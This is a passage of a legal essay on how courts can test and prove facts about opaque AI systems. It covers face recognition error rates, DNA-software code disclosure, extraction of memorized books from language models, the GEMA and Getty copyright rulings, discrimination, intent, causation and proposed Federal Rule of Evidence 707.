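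When the volunteer's photograph was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When it was not, the right answer was nobody. Whether the software gives that answer depends on the *threshold*, the similarity score that a photograph must exceed to count as a match:

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | False matches, Black women | False matches, white men |
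|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

The false match columns give the percentage of searches that returned at least one person when the person searched for was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, an expert who quoted the overall rate of 2.7% would understate the rate for Black women, which was almost four times as high. That higher rate comes from only 60 women, so the true rate could easily be 5% or 15%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then missed 13% of Black subjects, 9% of white subjects and 2% of Asian subjects.

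A false match endangers someone whose photograph is in the database. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person the police are looking for, so a search for an unknown Black woman mainly endangers other Black women.

Even the right row and column of this table may not fit a real search. All the test photographs were in focus, with the eyes visible. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the real database holds over 16.5 million facial records, about 92 times as many as in the test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses a rule that false matches rise in proportion to the number of photographs searched, as long as they remain rare. If that rule held for Cognitec's software, the overall rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become about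 17%. But it may not hold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some programs do not search by comparing photographs one at a time, so their error rates in large databases need separate tests. Police officers also review the candidates, and the laboratory did not measure how many false matches they catch.

NIST's work gives some support for relying on these tests. False matches happen mainly because two people look alike, which can happen even in excellent photographs. Poor photographs mainly cause missed matches, for example when a dark-skinned face is underexposed. A test on sharp images may therefore reveal much of the danger of false matches. NIST also uses demanding comparisons between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. However, the British laboratory notes that similarity scores can shift with image quality and that police may have to adjust the threshold, so a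 threshold that is safe for sharp photographs may not be safe for a blurred one.

The software that will power the Home Office's new face-matching service did much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds. But the laboratory found that range using the same searches it used to measure errors, and the result for Black women again rests on 60 people. By the usual calculation for a test with no errors, the software could still return a false match for about 5% of Black women.

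Small numbers also limit the test of Corsight's live system, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, only three volunteers, one Asian and two Black, set off false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, meaning that chance could easily explain any difference it saw. With only three alerts, however, the test was unlikely to detect a significant difference. At a threshold of 50, the difference was significant. Location mattered too, since the system recognized 93% of the watchlisted volunteers in one set of videos from Piccadilly Circus and 84% in one from Oxford Street. Every day of filming was bright and sunny, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform on a winter evening.

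Records of real use can fill some of these gaps. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were correct. That is good evidence about live alerts at the threshold those officers used, but poor evidence about a search of the national database with a still from a security camera.

A lawyer also has to find out which version and threshold the police used. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that Cognitec had reached version 5.9 and that its upgrades made the software more accurate and much less biased. Even if that is true, the upgrades do not help someone whom version 5.5 picked out. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces complained when a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects,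 and successfully lobbied to use the biased one. Defendants were unlikely to know any of this. Even the data protection regulator learned of the bias only in late 2025, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### Two courts and one DNA program

Most judges who have ruled on whether validation is enough were dealing with conventional software. The leading example is TrueAllele, which New York's highest court accepted in *People v. Wakefield*. People wrote the program's rules, and it is not a neural network. It analyzes samples that contain several people's DNA and estimates a likelihood ratio for the claim that the defendant's DNA is present. It does this by randomly trying many possible explanations of the sample.

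*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) compares two appeals in which defendants asked for the source code. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court overturned an order to disclose it. The judges thought published articles, patents and validation studies were enough to assess the program's reliability. They also thought the defense had less need for the code because its own declaration showed a good understanding of the method.

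In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele and had a financial interest in it, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. Counting unpublished work, his company or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 studies. The judges also found that none of the studies addressed whether the code correctly implemented the published method, and that every study predated the version used in the case.

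The company had offered to let a defense expert see the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance and with handwritten notes only. The expert would also have faced an automatic $1 million liability. The court found that these terms made meaningful review impossible.

The New Jersey court had the better argument about the version, just as a test of one of the 50 image networks is weak evidence of how another handles poor images. Perlin's authorship of his studies is a reason for caution, but it does not make them worthless. Independent laboratories could also learn a good deal about the program without its code. If its ratios are right, people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 tests. Such tests could expose serious exaggeration, but no feasible number of them could confirm a ratio in the trillions.

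Mistakes in another program, New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), helped the defense in *Pickett*. FST, a conventional program, used a similar method, and a federal judge had made the city disclose its code. An audit of that code found that the program left out parts of the DNA profile that carried little information. This could make a defendant look more likely to be guilty than the evidence warranted. The documentation did not reveal the omission, and an expert who knew only the method could not have found it.

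Courts have seldom followed *Pickett*. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to compel disclosure in 21. They conclude that the legal standard makes little difference, since courts refused under both *Frye* and *Daubert*. In *State v. Simmer* (2019), Nebraska's highest court applied *Daubert*, which lists testability as a factor, and still did not require independent testing of the code. But only four of the 24 proceedings applied *Daubert*, and one of them ended in disclosure, so there are too few cases to show whether the standard matters. The 21 refusals are also not independent judgments about the program. The *Pickett* court called earlier rulings in TrueAllele's favor a "house of cards" because they had relied uncritically on the same evidence from the developer.

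### Borrowed test results

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on out-of-state validation studies of COMPAS, including one from New York. COMPAS calculates a person's risk of reoffending, and no study had yet tested it on people in Wisconsin. Eric Loomis, who received a six-year prison sentence there, argued that he could not challenge the program without knowing how it calculated his risk. The court answered that he could check the facts about him that went into the score. Nobody has shown that COMPAS is a neural network, but his objection would apply to one.

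The court recognized this gap and ordered that reports containing COMPAS scores include a warning about it. The warning is accurate, but a judge who reads that nobody has validated the program in Wisconsin still doesn't know whether a high score there is too high, too low or about right. The state could have found out by comparing past scores with later arrests, without disclosing the formula.

New Jersey courts have gone further for facial recognition. Garrett cites *State v. Arteaga* (2023), in which an appeals court granted the defendant's request for information about the technology, and contrasts it with *Lynch v. State*, in which courts refused disclosure. Arteaga later settled his case because, he said, he did not want to gamble when he had children to go home to. The ruling helped him obtain evidence, but nobody tested at trial what that evidence could prove.

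The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches as of March 2026. Calculating an error rate from that number would require knowing how many arrests followed a match and how many mistakes went unnoticed. In one of these cases, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Checking the video would have cleared her without a better validation study.

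### What access would answer the question

Lawyers who follow *Pickett* may ask for a neural network's source code, but they would learn less from it than from FST's code. FST's mistake was a rule that somebody had written. The 50 image networks all had the same code, so an expert could not have learned from it which of them performed best on pixelated photographs. An expert reading a face recognition system's code could see how the software crops an image or applies the threshold, and might find an ordinary programming error, but could not tell how often the network confuses two women in poor light.

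Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. To find out whether an error rate holds for a particular case, a defense expert could use:

- *queries*, which let her run her own test images through the version that the police used
- *weights*, which let her run the same tests on her own computer, without the company seeing what she tries
- *logs*, which record the threshold, the other candidates and their scores, and perhaps how earlier searches turned out
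- *test data*, which show whether the company tested any images like the one in dispute

Querying the network is probably the best place for an expert to start, because it answers the question directly and reveals little about how the company built the network. The weights would help her more if she wanted to study the network's internals. Cen and colleagues also count expertise, computing power and infrastructure as forms of access, because an expert needs them to make use of the queries or weights she is given.

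Access to a model's code may not be enough to check its results. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model based on their students' test scores. An expert for the teachers saw part of the code but could not reproduce their ratings, because each rating depended on the scores of students across the district and the state. The judge declined to order the company behind EVAAS to disclose its secrets. The case settled when the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

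Cen and colleagues call the underlying problem the *privatization of proof*. A company can demand that its opponent justify a request for access, while keeping the information that would justify it. Pickett could point to FST's flaw only because another judge had already ordered the disclosure of FST's code. To resolve such disputes, Cen and colleagues propose a test in three steps:

1. Compare what each side has. The request fails if the party making it can already prove its point, or could not prove it even with everything the other side has.
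2. Compare the request with a baseline, the least access that would reproduce the basis of the claim. For a claim of biased hiring, this might be enough queries to reproduce the imbalance. The request passes if its benefit divided by its risk is at least as high as the baseline's.
3. Let the company offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, if it would be equally useful as proof and would not lower the ratio from step 2.

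A defendant who asks why an opaque network matched his face may not get an answer, because the company may not know either. He would do better to ask for the means to measure how often the network makes mistakes on images like the one in his case.

The second step is less convincing. Suppose the benefit of query access is $100,000 and the risk to the company is $10,000, a ratio of 10. The weights might have a benefit of $3 million and a risk of $1 million, a ratio of 3, so the judge would refuse them. If inspection in a secure room reduced the risk to $200,000, the ratio would be 15 and the judge would allow it. The outcome depends on an estimate of risk that the company is best placed to make and has a strong incentive to exaggerate. Cen and colleagues also measure benefit by what the party would have to spend to obtain similar access elsewhere. Weights are expensive to reproduce, so their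 measured benefit would be high even in a case where they prove nothing that queries could not.

The test also fits civil claims better than prosecutions because its baseline is the claimant's cause of action, which a criminal defendant does not have. The nearest equivalent is probably the access he would need to repeat the search that identified him and to try it on other people.

### A test built around the disputed image

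Suppose the police searched their database with a dark, blurred picture of a Black woman in her twenties, and prosecutors want to use the match at trial. An independent laboratory could run the same version of the software at the same threshold on a database of the same size. It would photograph other women of about her age and ethnicity with a similar camera in similar light. It would search for each woman twice, once with her photograph in the database to count misses, and once without it to count false matches. Both sides should agree on the method beforehand and see all the results.

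The laboratory would have to decide how closely its test cases should resemble the disputed one. The closer the resemblance, the fewer suitable people it will find. Perhaps 15 of the 401 British volunteers were Black women in their twenties. If the software made no false matches for 15 women, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. A larger group would give a more precise estimate, but for people less similar to the person in the disputed case. The laboratory could instead take existing photographs, since the British test database contained about 30,000 images of Black women, and blur and darken them to resemble the disputed picture. It would still need some real pictures taken in poor light, because the image networks that handled one defect well did not reliably handle another.

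Such a test would not fully satisfy Garrett and Rudin, because the disputed search could still be one of the rare mistakes. But it would replace a general average with a rate for searches like this one.

This fits the requirement in Rule 702 that an expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case. If the prosecution has tested the software only on sharp photographs, it has not shown that the software works on a dark, blurred one. The judge should exclude the match unless the prosecution can produce a test on comparable images. If that test finds few errors, the judge has good reason to admit the match, and the expert should tell the jury the error rate from that test instead of the one in the company's brochure.

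## What outputs alone can prove about a network

A court can use a test on comparable images to judge how far to trust a face match. But in a lawsuit about the network itself, the claimant has to prove, for example, that its weights contain her song, that it treats women worse than men, or that its maker intended the unequal treatment. The network's outputs may be her only evidence.

### Measuring whether a text is in the weights

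A novelist who sues an AI company may claim that its language model contains a copy of her book. Nobody could find the book by reading the model's weights, but an expert can give the model the opening of a passage and see whether it continues in the novelist's words. Researchers call this *extraction*, and they say a model has *memorized* a text if they can recover the text from it.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. The expert can therefore calculate how likely the model is to reproduce the next 50 tokens of the book exactly:

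P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token of the real continuation, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second if the first was right, and so on. If each of the 50 probabilities is 0.98, their product is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the model would reproduce the passage word for word about once in three attempts. If each is 0.5, which would be very good prediction for ordinary prose, the product is less than one in a quadrillion. An expert can get all 50 probabilities from a single run over the passage if the company lets the expert see them or has published the weights.

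Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran this test on 200 books and 14 models. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50, then repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

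Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The table compares it with two older models on the first Harry Potter book and on *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, had sued Meta. All three models trained on Books3, a pirated collection that includes both books. The percentages are the share of each book that lies in passages with at least the stated probability:

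| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

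In a random sample of passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6%. A company could truthfully cite that figure to argue that memorization is rare, but the figure is almost no evidence of whether the model memorized a particular book. Cooper and colleagues also got the model to write out nearly the whole of *Harry Potter*, 304 pages, from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their software searched for the most probable continuation and supplied the chapter headings.

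A high probability might only mean that a passage is easy to guess, so the researchers ran two checks. They tested Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on the same books. In one book that they describe in detail, it reproduced only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. They also tested Llama on novels published after its training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 passages in one novel had a probability of roughly one in ten quadrillion. These checks are good evidence that false positives are very rare, which would help the method under *Daubert*.

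A successful extraction proves that a text is in the weights, but not how it got there. Models from several companies memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both parts contain famous lines that are quoted all over the internet. A novelist who wants to prove that a company trained on a pirated copy should test passages that nobody quotes, or ask for the company's records.

### What a failed extraction leaves open

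One prompt that extracts a passage is enough to prove that the passage is in the weights, but to prove that it is not, an expert would have to rule out every prompt and every other way of recovering it. Even a reasonable test can miss most of the text that is there. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens. The weights were the same, so the short prompts had found only about a sixth of the text that the longer ones could extract.

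A test that counts only exact wording misses a passage that the model would reproduce with one word changed, although copyright can cover close imitations. A company can also add a filter that stops its chatbot from printing song lyrics, and an expert who tested only the chatbot would then find no lyrics, even though the model's weights had not changed.

A failed test has some probative force if the test was capable of finding memorized text. For several books, the share that the researchers could extract leveled off as the prompts grew longer. Text that still can't be extracted with an 800-token prompt is probably not recoverable by this method, though another method might recover it. A company that relies on a failed test should first have its expert show that the same procedure finds a text the model is known to have memorized. Otherwise, the jury can't tell whether the test failed because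 the model hadn't memorized the book or because the test was too weak to detect it.

### Lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on whether a network's weights can be an unlawful copy. In the German case, GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs and two models, 4 and 4o. The Munich regional court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), relies on a simple form of extraction. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" without web search, and it printed clearly recognizable versions of the lyrics. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

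OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the chatbot into printing the lyrics. To show that a user can make a chatbot print anything, OpenAI offered a riddle of 13 small questions, such as another word for "without breath" and the product of 6 and 6. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example helped GEMA. The riddle's questions determined the answer almost word by word, whereas GEMA's questions supplied little more than a title, so the lyrics had to come from somewhere other than the questions. The judges ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex.

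The judges then held that lyrics stored in a model's weights count as a reproduction under German and European copyright law. They wrote that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025), and GEMA did not have to identify which weights held each song. The judges compared the weights with an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and with a type of image file that scatters its information. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the legal exception for text and data mining covered copying to assemble the training data, but not the copies in the model.

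In the London case, Getty Images first brought broad claims over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating network that it said Stability AI had trained on millions of Getty photographs. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) recounts that Getty had dropped most of its copyright claims by the end of the trial. Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the allegedly infringing pictures. The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. It did not allege that the model contained any photographs.

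The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this. She wrote that the weights do not store an infringing copy and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that she sided with Getty on several other points, including that there was evidence Stability had used Getty's works in training and that offering the weights for download in the UK amounted to importing them.

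The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because GEMA proved that particular songs came out of the model, while Getty accepted that no photographs were in the model it challenged. The London judgment therefore does not prove that weights never contain copies, since the absence of copies was undisputed in that case, which also concerned a different kind of network. If Getty had extracted one of its photographs, the judge would have faced a question much closer to the one in Munich. Getty's trademark claim did rely on outputs, because some of the generated pictures carried marks like its watermark. Newton, in *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, describes Getty's success on that claim as very limited. The marks in the pictures suggest that the training images included watermarked ones, but not that the weights hold any particular photograph.

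Neither case is over. The published Munich judgment lists an appeal to the city's higher regional court, but no decision. In the High Court of Justice's later ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point on which she thought reasonable lawyers might differ. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists that appeal as pending. In July, LG München I (2026) ordered another defendant to stop copying several musical works in the United States to train a music-generating model. An American court took a third approach in Kadrey's case against Meta. According to Taylor Wessing, it considered memorization only as a possible harm to the market for the books, and did not ask whether the weights were copies.

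Critics of the Munich ruling think the judges inferred too much from short outputs. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the case, objects that some of the evidence was as short as a 25-word chorus, and that a model's ability to reproduce a text doesn't automatically mean that it stores the work. It cites an estimate that language models store only about 3.6 bits per weight. The first objection is fair if the claim is about a whole song, since reproducing the chorus doesn't prove that the model stores the rest. The estimate is weaker support for OpenAI. At 3.6 bits each, 70 billion weights could hold about 31 gigabytes, which is far less than the text a large model trains on but enough for tens of thousands of novels. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* disagrees with some of the judges' language but accepts that there was a reproduction, since German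 law requires only that someone can make the work perceptible again with suitable tools. That seems right for the lyrics the model produced.

### Discriminatory effect

Outputs can also prove that a network's decisions disadvantage a group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that hiring rules, in that case diploma and test requirements, can be unlawful because of their effects, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The claimant compares results across groups, and the employer may then defend the rule as necessary for the job.

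Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a network invites 300 of the men and 200 of the women to an interview. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 treated a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of a disparity. The gap is about five times the standard error, so chance alone would very rarely produce one this large. If 20 men and 20 women had applied and the network had invited six men and four women, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily have produced the gap.

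None of this requires anyone to understand the network. American employment law does ask the claimant to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, but since 1991 the statute has let her treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An employer who insists that its network is impossible to take apart would therefore be supporting her case for treating it as one practice.

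The totals don't show why the gap exists. Suppose 600 of the men and 400 of the women hold a professional certificate. Two quite different networks could have produced the same invitations:

| Applicants | Network X: men | Network X: women | Network Y: men | Network Y: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 300 of 600 | 200 of 400 | 180 of 600 | 80 of 400 |
| Without certificate | 0 of 400 | 0 of 600 | 120 of 400 | 120 of 600 |
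| All | 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |

Suppose two hiring networks, X and Y, each invite 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. X invites only applicants who hold a certificate, and it invites half of those holders in each sex. Y ignores the certificate. The employer may have a defense for X if the job really requires the certificate, but probably has none for Y. An expert can't distinguish the networks from the overall rates, but she can if she also has the results for applicants with and without the certificate. She doesn't need to examine the inside of either network. If two networks gave the same output for every possible application, no test of their outputs could distinguish them, but every applicant would also get the same result from both.

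### The reason for one decision

Outputs make it harder to prove discrimination against a particular person than against a group. Network Y rejected 800 women. If it had treated women as it treats men, it would have invited 100 more of them, so on these figures alone the chance that any given rejected woman is one of those 100 is one in eight. That is far short of "more likely than not", even though nobody doubts that Y discriminates.

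The US Supreme Court faced this problem with human decision-makers in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of the state's murder cases. The study found that, after allowing for 39 other factors, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to get a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The Court assumed the study was sound but ruled against him, five to four, because the study did not prove that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

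One person's inputs and outputs also cannot show why a program gave that person a particular score. Cen and colleagues make this point about Eric Loomis, who could not tell from his COMPAS score and the facts behind it whether a high score reflected something about him, an average for people like him, or a program that did not fit Wisconsin's population. Each explanation would have produced the same score but given him a different ground for complaint.

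An expert can run a network again with one fact changed, whereas McCleskey could not ask his jurors to repeat their deliberations with a Black victim. If the rejected applicant's expert resubmits her application as a man's and the network now invites her, she has good evidence that her sex made the difference in her case.

### Intent

Some laws require proof of what a person wanted, knew or relied on, as well as proof of a bad effect. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued that such tests will often fail for opaque systems because they depend on what someone could foresee or on the basis for a decision. With a deep network, there may be nobody who foresaw its conduct or can read the basis for its decision.

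American law forbids *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of canceling them, usually to move the price. Suppose a firm tells a network only to make money, and the network learns to place large orders and cancel nearly all of them. The trading record proves this pattern, but honest traders also cancel many orders when prices change, so the record is consistent with a lawful strategy. An expert could rerun the network and find that it places the large orders only when the firm stands to gain from the price they create. That would be strong evidence of how the orders benefit the firm, but not evidence that anyone at the firm intended it.

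The law looks for intent in people, who can testify, as Boonen did in *Quoine v B2C2*, or leave emails about what they noticed. But knowing about an effect is not always the same as wanting it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a case about job preferences for veterans, the US Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. An employer who saw network Y's results and used it anyway knew how it affected women, but a claimant might still fail to prove discriminatory purpose.

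Bathaee is right that there is a gap in the law, but it is narrower than his title suggests. It arises when the network does something harmful that nobody asked for or noticed. He proposes a sliding scale, in which courts would keep the usual tests of intent and causation when people supervise a system or can understand it, and relax them as it becomes more autonomous and less transparent.

### Causation

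Causation is less of a problem than intent, because a claimant rarely has to explain why a network made a mistake. She has to show that the harm would not have happened without the mistake and, in a negligence claim, that harm of this kind was foreseeable. In 2018 an Uber automated test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's system detected her and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, and it determined that a collision was imminent only when it was too late to avoid one. That sequence would help a court decide whether a car that had recognized her in time could have stopped, and what part the human operator in the driver's seat played, even though it does not show which weights were responsible.

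Foreseeability is also easier to prove than Bathaee's argument implies. In English law, for example, the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but not its full extent. Anyone who tests a driverless car can foresee that it might hit a pedestrian, even if they can't predict the exact failure. Bathaee's argument is stronger when the type of harm is new.

Other writers reply to him that explanation methods can now reconstruct what a system did, much as investigators reconstruct an accident, and that outputs once thought unforeseeable have become foreseeable. The first claim is partly true, within the limits of those methods, but the second doesn't follow, because an explanation produced after a crash may identify a cause that no reasonable engineer would have looked for beforehand. To prove foreseeability, the claimant needs evidence from before the crash, such as earlier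 near misses or a test that the company ran or should have run.

Sometimes a person makes the final decision, so the output alone cannot prove that the network contributed to the harm. Cen and colleagues describe *Mehrara v. Canada*, in which immigration authorities defended a program called Chinook 3+ as merely a way to display an applicant's file. Chinook is not itself an algorithm, but it showed officers a risk score that an algorithm had calculated and let them choose from a list of ready-made reasons for refusal. Even a complete explanation of the score would not prove that an officer had relied on it. A better test would compare how officers decided similar applications with different scores. If they refused far more of the high-scoring ones, the scores probably influenced officers' decisions overall, but a particular applicant would still need evidence about the officer who refused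 her.

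## Who bears the burden when nobody can explain the output

Sometimes nobody can establish whether a risk score influenced an immigration officer, or how often a face recognition system fails on pictures as dark as the one in the case. The rules on the burden of proof then determine which party loses.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. The *burden of production* is the duty to offer some evidence on a point before the court will consider it. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses the point if the evidence is evenly balanced. A legal system can put these burdens on different people. It can also order one side to hand over information, which may do more than shifting either burden to help a person who has no information.

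### The gap behind Rule 707

The main American attempt to settle who bears the burden is proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which is still a draft and may never become law.

An expert who relies on a network must satisfy Rule 702. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee on evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert. The party might submit a printout with a written certificate, or call a witness who "pressed the button" on a face search and does not know how the system works. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit.

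Judges can sometimes exclude such evidence anyway. Examples in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) include *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), in which a federal judge rejected evidence from ChatGPT because the party offering it had not identified the inputs ChatGPT relied on. The papers also cite *Puloka*, the enhanced-video case, in which the expert did not know which videos the software's makers had used to train it. But *Puloka* falls outside the gap, because an expert did offer that video.

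Under the proposed Rule 707 that the committee published in 2025, if a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would have applied if a witness had offered the same conclusion, the judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements (Zierman, 2026, *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*). According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the text exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers, and the committee's example was an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed.

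### Objections from opposite directions

The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) puts the total at more than 70, presumably including late comments. The even split is a little misleading, because opponents often wanted opposite things.

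The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the proposed rule would exclude too much, because judges might apply it to location data and surveillance footage that courts now admit routinely. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) predicts instead that the rule would let too much in by encouraging parties to offer unreliable evidence. A litigant who now assumes she needs an expert might read the rule as permission to do without one. The law firm Steptoe saw this as an advantage for some clients. Its *AI In The Courtroom* (2026) describes the rule as a "defined pathway" for a fraud defendant who wants the jury to see an AI analysis of the accounts.

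In *Summary of Allman Testimony regarding Proposed FRE 707*, Allman (2026), a former general counsel of the chemical company BASF, proposed dropping the link with Rule 702 and adopting a separate rule for black-box evidence. Judges would presume such evidence inadmissible unless the proponent showed good cause. His proposal resembles Garrett and Rudin's but is not limited to the prosecution. Furman's committee kept the link because an expert may rely on the same network that another party offers directly, and under separate rules the judge would have to apply two standards to it.

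The Department of Justice opposed any rule. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a 13-page letter. At the committee's meeting in May 2026, its representative called the problem anticipatory and argued that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how lawyers present evidence. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, answered that her colleagues were already seeing AI conclusions in their cases without experts. Both speakers had a stake, since prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to contest it. The committee's survey of federal judges asked about deepfakes, so it doesn't show whether Owens or the department was right.

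Owens and Roth, who had advised the committee on the rule from the start, both used Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones, to explain which software output it should cover. A copy of a phone's contents needs no expert. But if software then infers from the messages who the owner's key contact was, that is the kind of conclusion an analyst would draw, and at present a judge could admit it through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny. Roth's suggested wording, "computer-generated conclusions", fits this distinction better than "machine-generated evidence" does.

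### The redraft of May 2026

The committee's reporter prepared three revised versions. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred the version in between, under which a proponent would *ordinarily* need an expert, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It differs from the 2025 text in several ways:

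- It covers products of "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, with a definition from a 2020 statute.
- It sets out the four requirements of Rule 702 in full.
- It obliges the proponent to give reasonable notice.
- It drops the exemption for simple instruments, but leaves out facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps.

The proponent's expert would have to "explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". This could mean tracing how the weights turned a blurred face into a match, which hardly any expert could do for a deep network. It could also mean explaining why a match from this system should be believed, which a specialist in testing could do without understanding the network's internals.

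Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, a judge "should in most cases" find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable when nobody can explain how the system reached its result. The committee compares the proponent to an expert who relies on experience and must explain how that experience led to the conclusion. But the committee says a proponent can overcome the problem by showing through an expert how the machine "got trained" and by establishing, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

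Courts would therefore start by excluding the output of nearly every deep network, but the exception might let much of it in. A prosecutor who offers a match from a commercial face recognition system can usually find a study reporting a low error rate and someone to describe how the system was trained. If any such study were enough for admission, the phrase "in most cases" would mean very little.

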